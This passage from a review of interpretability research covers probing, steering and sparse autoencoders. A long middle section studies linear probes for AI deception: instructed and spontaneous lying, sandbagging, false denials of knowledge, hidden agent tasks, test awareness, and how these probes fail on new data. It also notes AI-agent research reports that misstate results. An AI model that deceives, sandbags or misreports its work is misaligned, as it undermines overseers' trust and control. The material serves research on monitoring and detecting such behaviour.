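Other concepts have a clear structure that needs more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped the learned directions by similarity, kept only one group's contribution to each activation, and plotted the result in the plane where it varied most. In some of these plots, the days of the week or the months of the year appeared in order around a circle. When they changed positions on the circle while models answered questions such as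 which day comes two days after Monday, the answers changed as expected from the new positions.

A standard probe would miss this circular structure. If Monday is at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1 and the other days follow at steps of 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, then along the direction that points to Monday, Monday has the value 1, Tuesday and Sunday have 0.62, and the other days have less. A linear probe for Monday with a threshold of 0.8 therefore classifies every day correctly, and so do similar probes for the other six days. A researcher who ran all seven probes could conclude that each day has its own direction.

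Steering would give a different impression, because no single vector changes every day to Monday. Moving an activation to Monday requires adding (0.38, 0.78) if it starts at Sunday but (0.38, −0.78) if it starts at Tuesday. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.62.

Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama 3 model add two-digit numbers. They applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to the activations for consecutive numbers. They found waves that repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, along with a steady increase as the numbers grew. Together these form a spiral. Replacing the activations with points from a fitted spiral preserved much of their effect on the models' addition.

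Whether such a representation counts as linear depends on what the probe is looking for. Suppose the model represents n by

(n/100, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

A linear probe can read the size of n from the first entry and detect whether the last digit is 7 from the other two. It cannot separate even numbers from odd ones, because they alternate around the circle. Adding a fourth entry, cos(πn), makes them linearly separable, since it is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. As with OthelloGPT, whether a concept proves linear can depend on the labels used.

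Circles and spirals were relatively easy to recognise because days and numbers have a known order. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that doesn't need a known order, grouping activations into dense clusters of any shape and treating each cluster as a concept. In nine versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Tulu models, the clusters covered a median of 45% of tokens. The paper uses the clusters to compare layers and models, so its results don't show how many of the concepts a linear probe would miss.

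### Seventeen concepts in one benchmark

The relations discussed so far connect pairs of words or names. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tests 17 concepts in longer passages, such as academic tone, toxicity and hedging, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most of the 37,693 passages are 300 to 500 tokens long. The paper mainly compares 19 ways of pooling, or combining the activations of all tokens in a passage into one vector, but it also reports how well a linear probe detects each concept.

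The table groups the concepts by how Agarwal obtained the negative examples. The scores are averages over the three models and all the pooling methods:

| Negative examples | Concepts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from different sources | academic tone, bureaucratic language, code documentation, narrative, depression | above 0.90 |
| Passages from different sources | numerical precision | 0.70–0.90 |
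| The same sources, without planning words | planning | 0.96 |
| The same sources, with the opposite label | IMDB sentiment, toxicity, deference | 0.70–0.90 |
| Rewritten versions of the positive passages | frustration, conditionality | 0.70–0.90 |
| Rewritten versions of the positive passages | causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality | 0.39–0.41 |
| Rewritten versions of the positive passages | negation density | near chance |

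Agarwal attributes the low scores to the models not representing the hardest concepts well at the chosen layer. But the scores also vary with how the data was constructed. For academic tone, the positive passages are abstracts of scientific papers and the negative ones are Reddit posts. For bureaucratic language, they are US bills and Yelp reviews. As with Sahoo and colleagues' types of reasoning, a probe could get a nearly perfect score by detecting the source. Agarwal took the two classes from different sources to prevent this, but doing so makes it possible.

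Numerical precision is a partial exception, since it scores below 0.90 even though its two classes come from different sources, scientific abstracts and news articles. Planning is the easiest concept, and both its classes come from the same three sources. But its negative passages exclude a list of planning keywords, so a probe may only need to detect those words.

The rewritten passages have the opposite problem. For causation, Agarwal made the negative version of a passage by removing words that express a causal link. This controls well for topic, but the two texts are several hundred tokens long and differ in only a few words, so combining all the tokens into one vector can make the difference tiny. The design doesn't always produce low scores. For frustration, plain averaging over tokens gave an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama.

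### Why are some scores below chance?

Scores of 0.39 to 0.41, which Agarwal calls "near chance", are far enough below 0.5 to suggest that the probe systematically points the wrong way. The data split may be the reason. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the examples into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth. If the split doesn't keep paired passages together, about 80% of test passages have their other version in the training data, with the opposite label.

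A simple model shows what can happen then. Suppose a passage's activation is p + yd, where p represents its topic, y is +1 for the original version and −1 for the rewritten one, and d is the direction of the concept. Let all topics be perpendicular to each other and to d, with squared length P, and let d have squared length D. If a difference-of-means probe trains on N examples, half from each class, a test passage whose other version is in the training data gets the score

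2y(D − P/N)

The score has the correct sign only if D is greater than P/N. Otherwise the topic outweighs the concept in the score, and the probe gives the passage the label of its other version. PoolBench has about 1,400 training passages per concept, so N is about 1,120, and the probe mislabels these passages if the concept's squared length is less than 1/1,120 of the topic's. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights should behave similarly.

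Two results in PoolBench support this explanation. One pooling method uses only the first token, which is the same for every passage and so carries no information about the topic. Its AUROC for causation on Llama was 0.50, compared with 0.41 for averaging over all tokens. Non-linear probes also did worse than linear ones on the hardest concepts, by up to 0.18, which would make sense if the more flexible probes are better at memorising passages. Keeping both versions of each passage in the same data split would test the explanation directly.

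The low scores are weak evidence that the models don't represent these concepts. Llama's AUROC on conditionality was 0.75 instead of 0.42 when the pooling method used only the last four tokens. Llama also represents at least some grammar, since Specht and colleagues classify 45% of the concepts they found in its instruction-tuned version as purely syntactic.

Probes also succeeded with closely matched negatives in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which studied six moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, in OLMo models. Each moral sentence has a neutral counterpart of similar length, grammar and topic, and each pair is kept together in either the training or the test data. Probes that distinguished dilemmas between two of these concerns from matched neutral sentences were 94.2% accurate on average. The sentences are much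 shorter than PoolBench's passages, so the moral content makes up more of each text. The datasets are also very small, with 40 pairs per concern and 20 per dilemma.

The directions for the six concerns had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts that Reblitz-Richardson built in the same way. The models therefore seem to have partly separate but related directions for different moral concerns, which a single probe for "moral" against "neutral" could not have shown.

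### Is IMDB sentiment non-linear?

PoolBench also tests for non-linearity by comparing a linear probe with a small neural network. Agarwal flagged a concept as non-linear if the network's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher. IMDB sentiment was flagged on Llama and Gemma but not on Mistral, where the difference was 0.027. The two flags are surprising because film-review sentiment is one of the best-established examples of a linear concept.

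The flag applies only to activations averaged over the whole passage. On Llama, a linear probe on these averages had an AUROC of 0.88, so the network must have reached about 0.91. A linear probe on the last token reached 0.93. Sentiment is therefore linearly readable in Llama, but averaging over hundreds of tokens obscures it. The last-token score also conflicts with Agarwal's statement that the best pooling method beats the last token by at least 0.042 on every medium-difficulty concept in every model. For IMDB on Llama, the appendix gives that method only 0.90.

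For other concepts, PoolBench contradicts itself. The main text lists legal formality and negation density among the six non-linear concepts on Llama and Gemma, but reports that the neural network did worse than the linear probe on both. It also reports that five of the six fail on Mistral, whereas the appendix reports that all six pass. The conditionality scores are also hard to reconcile. Conditionality averages 0.50 on Llama, so the other two models would have to average at least 0.80 to bring the overall average into the range that the main text reports.

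IMDB sentiment is the only flagged concept for which the main text and the appendix clearly agree on all three models. Even so, a threshold of 0.02, which one appendix figure uses instead of 0.03, would make IMDB sentiment non-linear on Mistral as well.

### Does the architecture make concepts linear?

While the frequency explanation attributes linearity to a model's training data, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) attributes it to the transformer architecture. Transformers use a linear step to turn the final activation into scores for the next token, and attention applies linear transformations to the information it copies between tokens. Saurez and colleagues argue that any feature a model passes through such a linear step must occupy the same directions in every context.

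Their theorem concerns features that a linear step can recover. In simplified form, a feature f qualifies if there is a vector w such that

w·h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where h(c) is the activation and g turns the feature's value into a number. The conclusion follows almost immediately. If the same w works in every context, the information it reads always lies along w. But this assumes most of what a probing study is trying to find out, namely that a linear function can read the concept and that it works on all texts rather than on one dataset.

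The theorem also allows a feature to have more than one direction. It is compatible with circles, because a weekday's horizontal and vertical positions on its circle can each satisfy the condition. Saurez and colleagues treat a feature with a single direction as a special case.

In one experiment, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear last step with a small neural network. The model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%. With some other random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a transformer can store an answer non-linearly if a non-linear component reads it. Ordinary transformers have such components, the MLP blocks, in every layer, so the argument does not rule out non-linear features in the middle layers, where most probing is done.

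Saurez and colleagues also tested whether a word's own activation gives the direction for its concept. If so, the activation for "France" should resemble the one for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86% to 98% of LLaMA3-8B's attention heads, descriptions of countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions matched the right names better than the wrong ones. These concepts all have one-word or very short names, which suits a theory about predicting tokens. The result is weaker evidence about relations such as part and whole, or properties of a passage such as hedging.

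Architecture alone cannot explain why one relation is linear and another is not. OLMo-7B's architecture is the same for constellations as for capitals, and it doesn't change during training. Yet good linear maps appeared only for some relations, and they appeared as exposure increased. The two explanations are compatible if the architecture makes linear representations useful and frequent exposure makes a model more likely to learn them.

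These explanations lead to different expectations about a concept that nobody has tested, such as whether a contract is unfair. If the model is about to answer "fair" or "unfair", the difference between those two words' scores is a linear function of the last activation, so the architecture guarantees a direction there. That guarantee doesn't extend to the middle layers while the model is still reading the contract, or ensure that a probe trained on leases will find a direction that works on employment contracts. If the frequency explanation is right, common kinds of unfairness are more likely to be linear than rare ones. But its thresholds come from pairs of names that a computer can count, and nobody has worked out the equivalent count for unfairness.

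## Do probes for deception hold up outside their training data?

Research on deception relies heavily on simple contrasts because models seldom lie unless something in the prompt encourages it. Lies are also hard to identify. Most of this research defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and a model that says something false may be mistaken. Researchers therefore instruct a model to lie or give it a deceptive role, train a probe on the results, and hope that the probe will also detect lies the model tells without such prompting.

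### Training on an instruction to deceive

The best-known example is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's method. Each factual statement, taken from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, appears twice in the training data, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to predict which instruction came before the statement, using the statement without its last five tokens (for example, "The blue whale is the").

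Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in three settings: role play, concealing insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the reported detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. With the corrected threshold, the detection rate on role play fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary responses used to set it. The error does not affect the AUROC values.

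The training label is "the instruction was deceptive", which is not the same as "the model lied". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If the model never lies under the honest instruction and always lies under the deceptive one, the agreement is 1, and a probe's score on such data cannot show whether it learned to detect the lie or the instruction. In a control experiment, the responses gave no answer and so could not be lies, but probes could still identify from them which instruction the model had received.

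Transfer between topics also doesn't show whether a probe detects deception or the format of the prompt. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer among lies about geography, science and history, but every lie comes after the same role-play template and every honest answer comes after a short, direct question. Apollo Research's tests are more informative because their scenarios differ from the training data in more than topic.

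### Smaller models and other test sets

An August 2026 replication on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters had much weaker results. It trained a probe on each of Apollo Research's three test sets and tested it on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the probe's training dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset.

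In all five models, probes trained on role play tended to score sandbagging as less deceptive than examples without it, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Excluding these five transfers, the mean AUROC is still only 0.52. As in the earlier toy example, a confound whose correlation with the label reverses between datasets could explain these low scores. Reversing the probes' output would raise their AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a user would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that the output should be reversed.

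These results do not contradict the original ones, because these probes were trained on the test sets, not on pairs of instructions. The small models also processed responses written by the 70B model, so the lies were not their own. The role-play set consists of free conversation, and the sandbagging set consists of multiple-choice answers. Even the 1B model had an AUROC of at least 0.99 within the sandbagging set, which hints that the probe relies on a shortcut in the text.

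Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B with the original instructions, then tested it on ten datasets of responses the model had written itself. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game whose prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe could therefore separate the classes in nearly every dataset, but often not along the direction learned from the instructions.

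Across 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of statements only 2.5%. Truth probes depend much more on their statements. The difference comes from the design, in which each statement appears under both instructions, so its content largely cancels out.

### Liars' Bench

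*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains seven datasets with a total of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of instructions perform near chance on most of these datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

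In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it does know. These are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| Method | All replies | Only replies that read "I do not know the answer." |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained probe, layer 20 | 0.12 | – |
| Instruction-trained probe, layer 40 | 0.936 | 0.779 |
| Random directions, layer 40 (97.5th percentile) | 0.926 | 0.733 |
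| Checking whether the reply denies knowledge | 0.916 | 0.5 |

The probe at layer 40 seems to detect lies well, but checking whether a reply is a denial works almost as well. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. When all the replies have the same wording, the probe still does better than most random directions. That remaining signal could reflect what the model knows or only differences between the questions. At the benchmark's threshold, the probe flags none of the lies.

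*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) trained small neural networks to detect one kind of lie from Liars' Bench, lies told because a system prompt instructs the model to deceive. With the most data and access, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on others. Using only the text of the question and reply gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.91 on the first kind, depending on the model, so much of the 0.99 does not require activations. Beyond about 560 training examples, adding more of the same kind tended to make detection of the other kinds slightly worse.

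### Fine-tuning a whole model to detect lies

A linear probe might be too simple to learn a general concept of lying. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, used fine-tuned Gemma-3 models instead of probes to judge whether a response was a lie. The lies came from 12 settings, including being pressured to contradict a known fact, pretending to be weak at chess, and agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion.

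Fine-tuning the whole model on half of the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the original model to judge. As with TruthfulQA, fine-tuning did not solve the transfer problem.

Transfer depended on how similar the settings looked. Detectors trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on feigned weakness at chess, but those trained on factual lies did not work on role play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

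- A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, and so cannot tell that its explanation is false.
- Some supposed lies may be automatic reactions to a cue.
- A model playing a role may temporarily hold different beliefs.

In each case, the label "lie" would cover different internal states. The labels were also uncertain: about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

### Test sets that look like tests

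Good transfer between test sets may still say little about ordinary use if the test sets share an artificial style. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish tests from real use. They then applied it to four datasets from deception research:

| Dataset | Prompts classified as tests |
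|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Sandbagging | 94.2% |
| Role play | 80.6% |
| AI Liar, a set of short scenarios | 37.0% |

In some of the data, deceptive conversations also tended to look more like tests than honest ones did. If that pattern holds up, a probe could gain some accuracy on deception by detecting that a conversation looks artificial.

The style of the test sets also matters when choosing the threshold at which a probe flags a response as deceptive. Researchers usually set this threshold using Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions that Nguyen and colleagues' probe clearly separated from the deception sets. A threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca responses may flag a different share of honest responses in an insider-trading scenario. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest responses in each dataset, the instruction-trained probe caught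 32% of Llama's lies.

However, a probe trained to detect tests may only detect their format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user requests. When she had user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When she trained it on data in which format and purpose varied separately, the figure fell to 7.2%. Nguyen and colleagues used different training data, so their probe may be less affected. Whether their probe detected purpose or format, the deception datasets still differ from ordinary requests.

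### Scale, training data or the concept of deception?

Scale explains part of the difference between studies. Cooney and colleagues applied the instruction-based method to 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using trivia questions and 64 different prompts that encourage lying. Detection improved with a model's general capability, but size alone predicted it poorly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest responses, was 0.89 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.84 for the older Llama-3.3-70B. Probes can still transfer poorly in large models. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes for the 70B model on one dataset at a time, the AUROC averaged 0.983 on the same dataset and 0.732 on others.

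Training on instructed lies may not be the main reason probes transfer poorly between datasets. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones, which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told because a scenario gave it an incentive. The best probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Transfer in the other direction was nearly perfect, at 0.999. The 0.06 loss from training on instructed lies is much smaller than the losses between datasets, perhaps because the same process generated both sets of scenarios and kept their format similar.

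More varied training data seem to help, though not in every study. Training on all the other datasets together raised the 70B model's average AUROC on an unseen dataset from 0.732 to 0.850. Hopkins and colleagues found no such benefit from combining lie types, but they had only 12 settings. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehoods. Its best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 at identifying the steps in which an AI agent pursued a hidden task.

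In that test, the negative examples included earlier steps by agents with the same hidden instruction, so detecting the instruction would not have been enough. Performance kept improving as the researchers added data, but every training sample drew on all 28 families, so this shows the benefit of more data, not of more variety. Most training examples and the agent test ended with a follow-up question about the model's behaviour, which probably made their formats more similar. The more complex probes had little advantage over averaged linear probes on most of the larger models.

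The datasets also differ in what they label as deception. A deceptive instruction, a false denial of knowledge and a character's lie may not involve the same internal state, and Ying and colleagues had already found that truth probes fail on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson gave a truthful answer that was bad for the company. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not.

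Natarajan and colleagues raised their average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797 by choosing the best of 16 deception-specific instruction pairs for each dataset. The best single pair for all datasets reached 0.721. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because they chose the pairs using the test labels. However, the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so at least some of the differences between kinds of deception are real. Natarajan and colleagues advise against looking for a universal detector. The results from 28 families suggest that one detector can cover much more than they expected, though it may do this by combining several narrower signals.

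## Do interpretability methods keep their results on new datasets?

The choice of dataset can affect conclusions about a whole method as well as about a single concept. A method may beat simpler ones on the dataset its developers first chose and lose to them on others. Researchers have now made comparisons across dozens of datasets for sparse autoencoders and for steering.

### Sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets

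If a sparse autoencoder's features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that reads only a few of those features should need less data and pick up fewer irrelevant properties than a probe on the raw activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 classification datasets. The tasks include spotting front-page headlines, recognising the names of basketball players and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

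Most of the experiments used the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the activations themselves, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

Choosing the best of many sparse-autoencoder probes by their test scores would have given them an unfair advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and only then measures it on test data. They compared this researcher's results with and without sparse-autoencoder probes among the options:

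| Condition | What changed | Effect of sparse-autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | slightly lower average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to half the training labels flipped at random | no average gain |
| Shifted test data | texts translated, altered or made more extreme | often worse than logistic regression |

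In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The shift test used only eight datasets.

Under standard conditions, the imagined researcher chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. Having another method to choose from can lower average performance, because a method sometimes gets the best validation score by luck.

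One feature responded to the phrase "living room" and had an AUROC of 0.99 at identifying English texts that contained the phrase. On French translations of those texts, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A researcher who saw only the English texts could easily have taken it for a feature about living rooms in general.

The features also revealed faults in the datasets. In a set of human and ChatGPT texts, a punctuation feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar did not match many of the labels. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, that 25% of a sample of the labels were wrong. The researchers could also find both faults with logistic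 regression, but the single feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

### Why an earlier comparison was more favourable

In 2024 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that probes on sparse-autoencoder features slightly outperformed probes on raw activations. They used one dataset and summarised each text by taking the maximum of each feature, or of each raw dimension for the baseline, over all tokens. This suits features better, because a large value means that a feature is strongly present, while the maximum of a raw dimension has no particular meaning. PoolBench also showed that the way tokens are combined can greatly change a probe's score.

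Kantamneni and colleagues varied both sides of the comparison:

| Sparse-autoencoder probe | Ordinary probe | Sparse autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| maximum over tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| better of the two | better of last token and a learned weighting of tokens | 8.7% |

These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports 60. Either way, they are based on a small number of wins.

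Suppose a method has a 19.6% chance of winning on each dataset, independently of the others. A researcher who tries ten datasets then has an 89% chance of at least one win. If the method has only a 2.2% chance on each dataset, the chance of at least one win is still 20%. One favourable dataset is therefore weak evidence for a method, especially if the baseline is weak.

Probing is only one use of sparse autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a perfect set of features might help a probe only slightly. They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines features that indicate whether a question is answerable. In Gemma 2, ordinary probes did better than these features within a domain, and the features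 transferred inconsistently to other domains.

### AxBench and the reply of 2026

AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares methods on both detecting concepts and steering towards them. Its concepts come from the published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, which a language model had written after looking at the texts that activate each feature. For detection, each method scores texts with and without the concept, and the measure is AUROC. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards a concept. A second language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for following the instruction (i), including the concept (c) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

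score = 3 / (1/i + 1/c + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore scores 0 if it produces an answer that is full of references to baseball but doesn't follow the instruction.

Difference of means worked best for detecting concepts. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks, even though the concepts came from their own features.

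One possible reason is that the descriptions were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its published description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Using this feature to steer towards scientific authors will fail even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, which covered subjects from cooking to physics. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They then discarded rare tags, along with features that appeared to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

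With these labels, steering Gemma-2-9B with features from several forums scored about the same as AxBench's reference for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Prompting still scored higher. The result is therefore more modest than the claim in the paper's full title that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines".

Several things changed at once:

- **The features.** Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best matches. When they tested 100 random features with the original descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. Features chosen by their method steered better than random ones even with the original descriptions, so better labels explain only part of the gain.
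- **The concepts.** Forum tags are simpler than many of the original descriptions, and prompting improved on them too. LoRA might have improved as well, but its score comes from the old concepts.
- **The strength.** Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each feature, and they write that AxBench used one strength for all. AxBench's own description has the strength chosen for each concept, so this difference may be smaller than they suggest.

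The two studies therefore measure different things. AxBench measures how well a user can steer towards a given concept with the feature that supposedly matches it. The reply shows that some features steer well towards some concepts, which is less useful to somebody whose concept is not among the 50 best matches. The design of the test partly determines which method looks best, as it did when researchers ranked explanation methods on SST-2.

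Jørgensen and Hansen consider feature steering more useful for research than for controlling models in practice, where they describe it as "controlled damage". If strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be just a quirk of the forum posts.

### How often does steering go the wrong way?

Early work on steering had the same weakness as the showcase for sparse autoencoders. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that researchers tested different methods on their own datasets, which makes the results hard to compare. It also describes a re-evaluation in which contrastive activation addition, a popular method, was less effective than earlier reports suggested.

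Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied this method to 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-chat. Most of the datasets contain questions, written by a language model, about a trait or behaviour. Each question has two possible answers, labelled A and B, and one of them shows the behaviour. The steering vector v is the difference of means between activations at the two answer labels. The researchers added λv to the activation at the last token, for values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured

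m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to m as λ increases. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that steering moved between 3% and 50% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the dataset, but the average effect was positive for every type of prompt used to derive the vectors.

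The average slope can be positive even when many individual slopes are negative. If the slopes in a dataset are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the negative share is Φ(−μ/s). This is 3% when the mean is 1.9 standard deviations above zero, but 31% when it is half a standard deviation above.

Some of the variation in how well steering worked came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised which answer was A and which was B so that the vector would not simply point towards one of the letters, but steering still worked better in some datasets when the desired answer was A, and in others when it was B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", which of them was the desired answer also affected how well steering worked.

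Balancing the data does not prevent this. For example, suppose the slope is 1 + 1.5p, where p is +1 if the desired answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The slope is then 2.5 when the desired answer is "Yes" and −0.5 when it is "No". With half the inputs in each group, the average slope is 1, so steering appears to work even though it moves every input in the "No" group the wrong way.

Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model, since largely the same datasets were easy to steer in both models. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets where the differences between paired activations agreed more in direction. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that, for sentiment, a shared direction captured only part of the difference between the two versions of an event.

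Steering vectors derived from the same examples but with different prompts worked about equally well, even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. This is another reason not to conclude that two directions represent different concepts because their cosine similarity is low.

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors with new prompts, such as a user's instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. To judge transfer, they divided the steerability of the original vector by that of a vector derived from the new prompts:

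relative steerability = s(v_old, new prompts) / s(v_new, new prompts)

A value of 1 means that nothing was lost. Steering vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with new ones, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This limits their usefulness, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show.

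*Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* proposes separating a concept's direction into a part that all contexts share and parts specific to each context. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a measure to predict where steering will work and tests it on 24 concept families. Braun describes a more ambitious long-term goal of predicting, from a description alone, whether a behaviour can be steered.

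### Re-running interpretability research

Re-running a project's code may also fail to reproduce a finding on its original data. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a project's report, re-runs its code and answers a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects, but only ten were by human researchers, including Hernandez and colleagues' study of linear relations. AI agents produced the other twenty. Ten of those tried to replicate known findings, and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

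More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the results supported the conclusions. One report by an AI agent gave a correlation of 0.66, but the re-run gave 0.72 because the original code used only the first 20 examples, and this was not disclosed. Another report claimed strong support for a hypothesis that its own results contradicted. Among the human projects, one lacked the code for some of its published experiments, and another had a notebook file that would not open.

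These figures do not mean that 90% of the findings are wrong. The reproducibility checklist has up to eleven items, including whether any code repeats an earlier block, and an item passed only if it passed in all three evaluation runs. If each of eleven items passed 80% of the time, independently, about 91% of projects would fail at least one (1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.91).

The test of generalisation was much more lenient. The agent had up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one working example was enough to pass, so a pass shows that a finding holds somewhere else but not how widely. Every failure was in a human project, partly because their code was often written for a particular architecture. In some cases the agent checked only whether early layers had a similar function in another model, which the human experts considered insufficient.

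The agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures they identified and 51 they missed. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer.

### In what respects can a finding carry over to another model?

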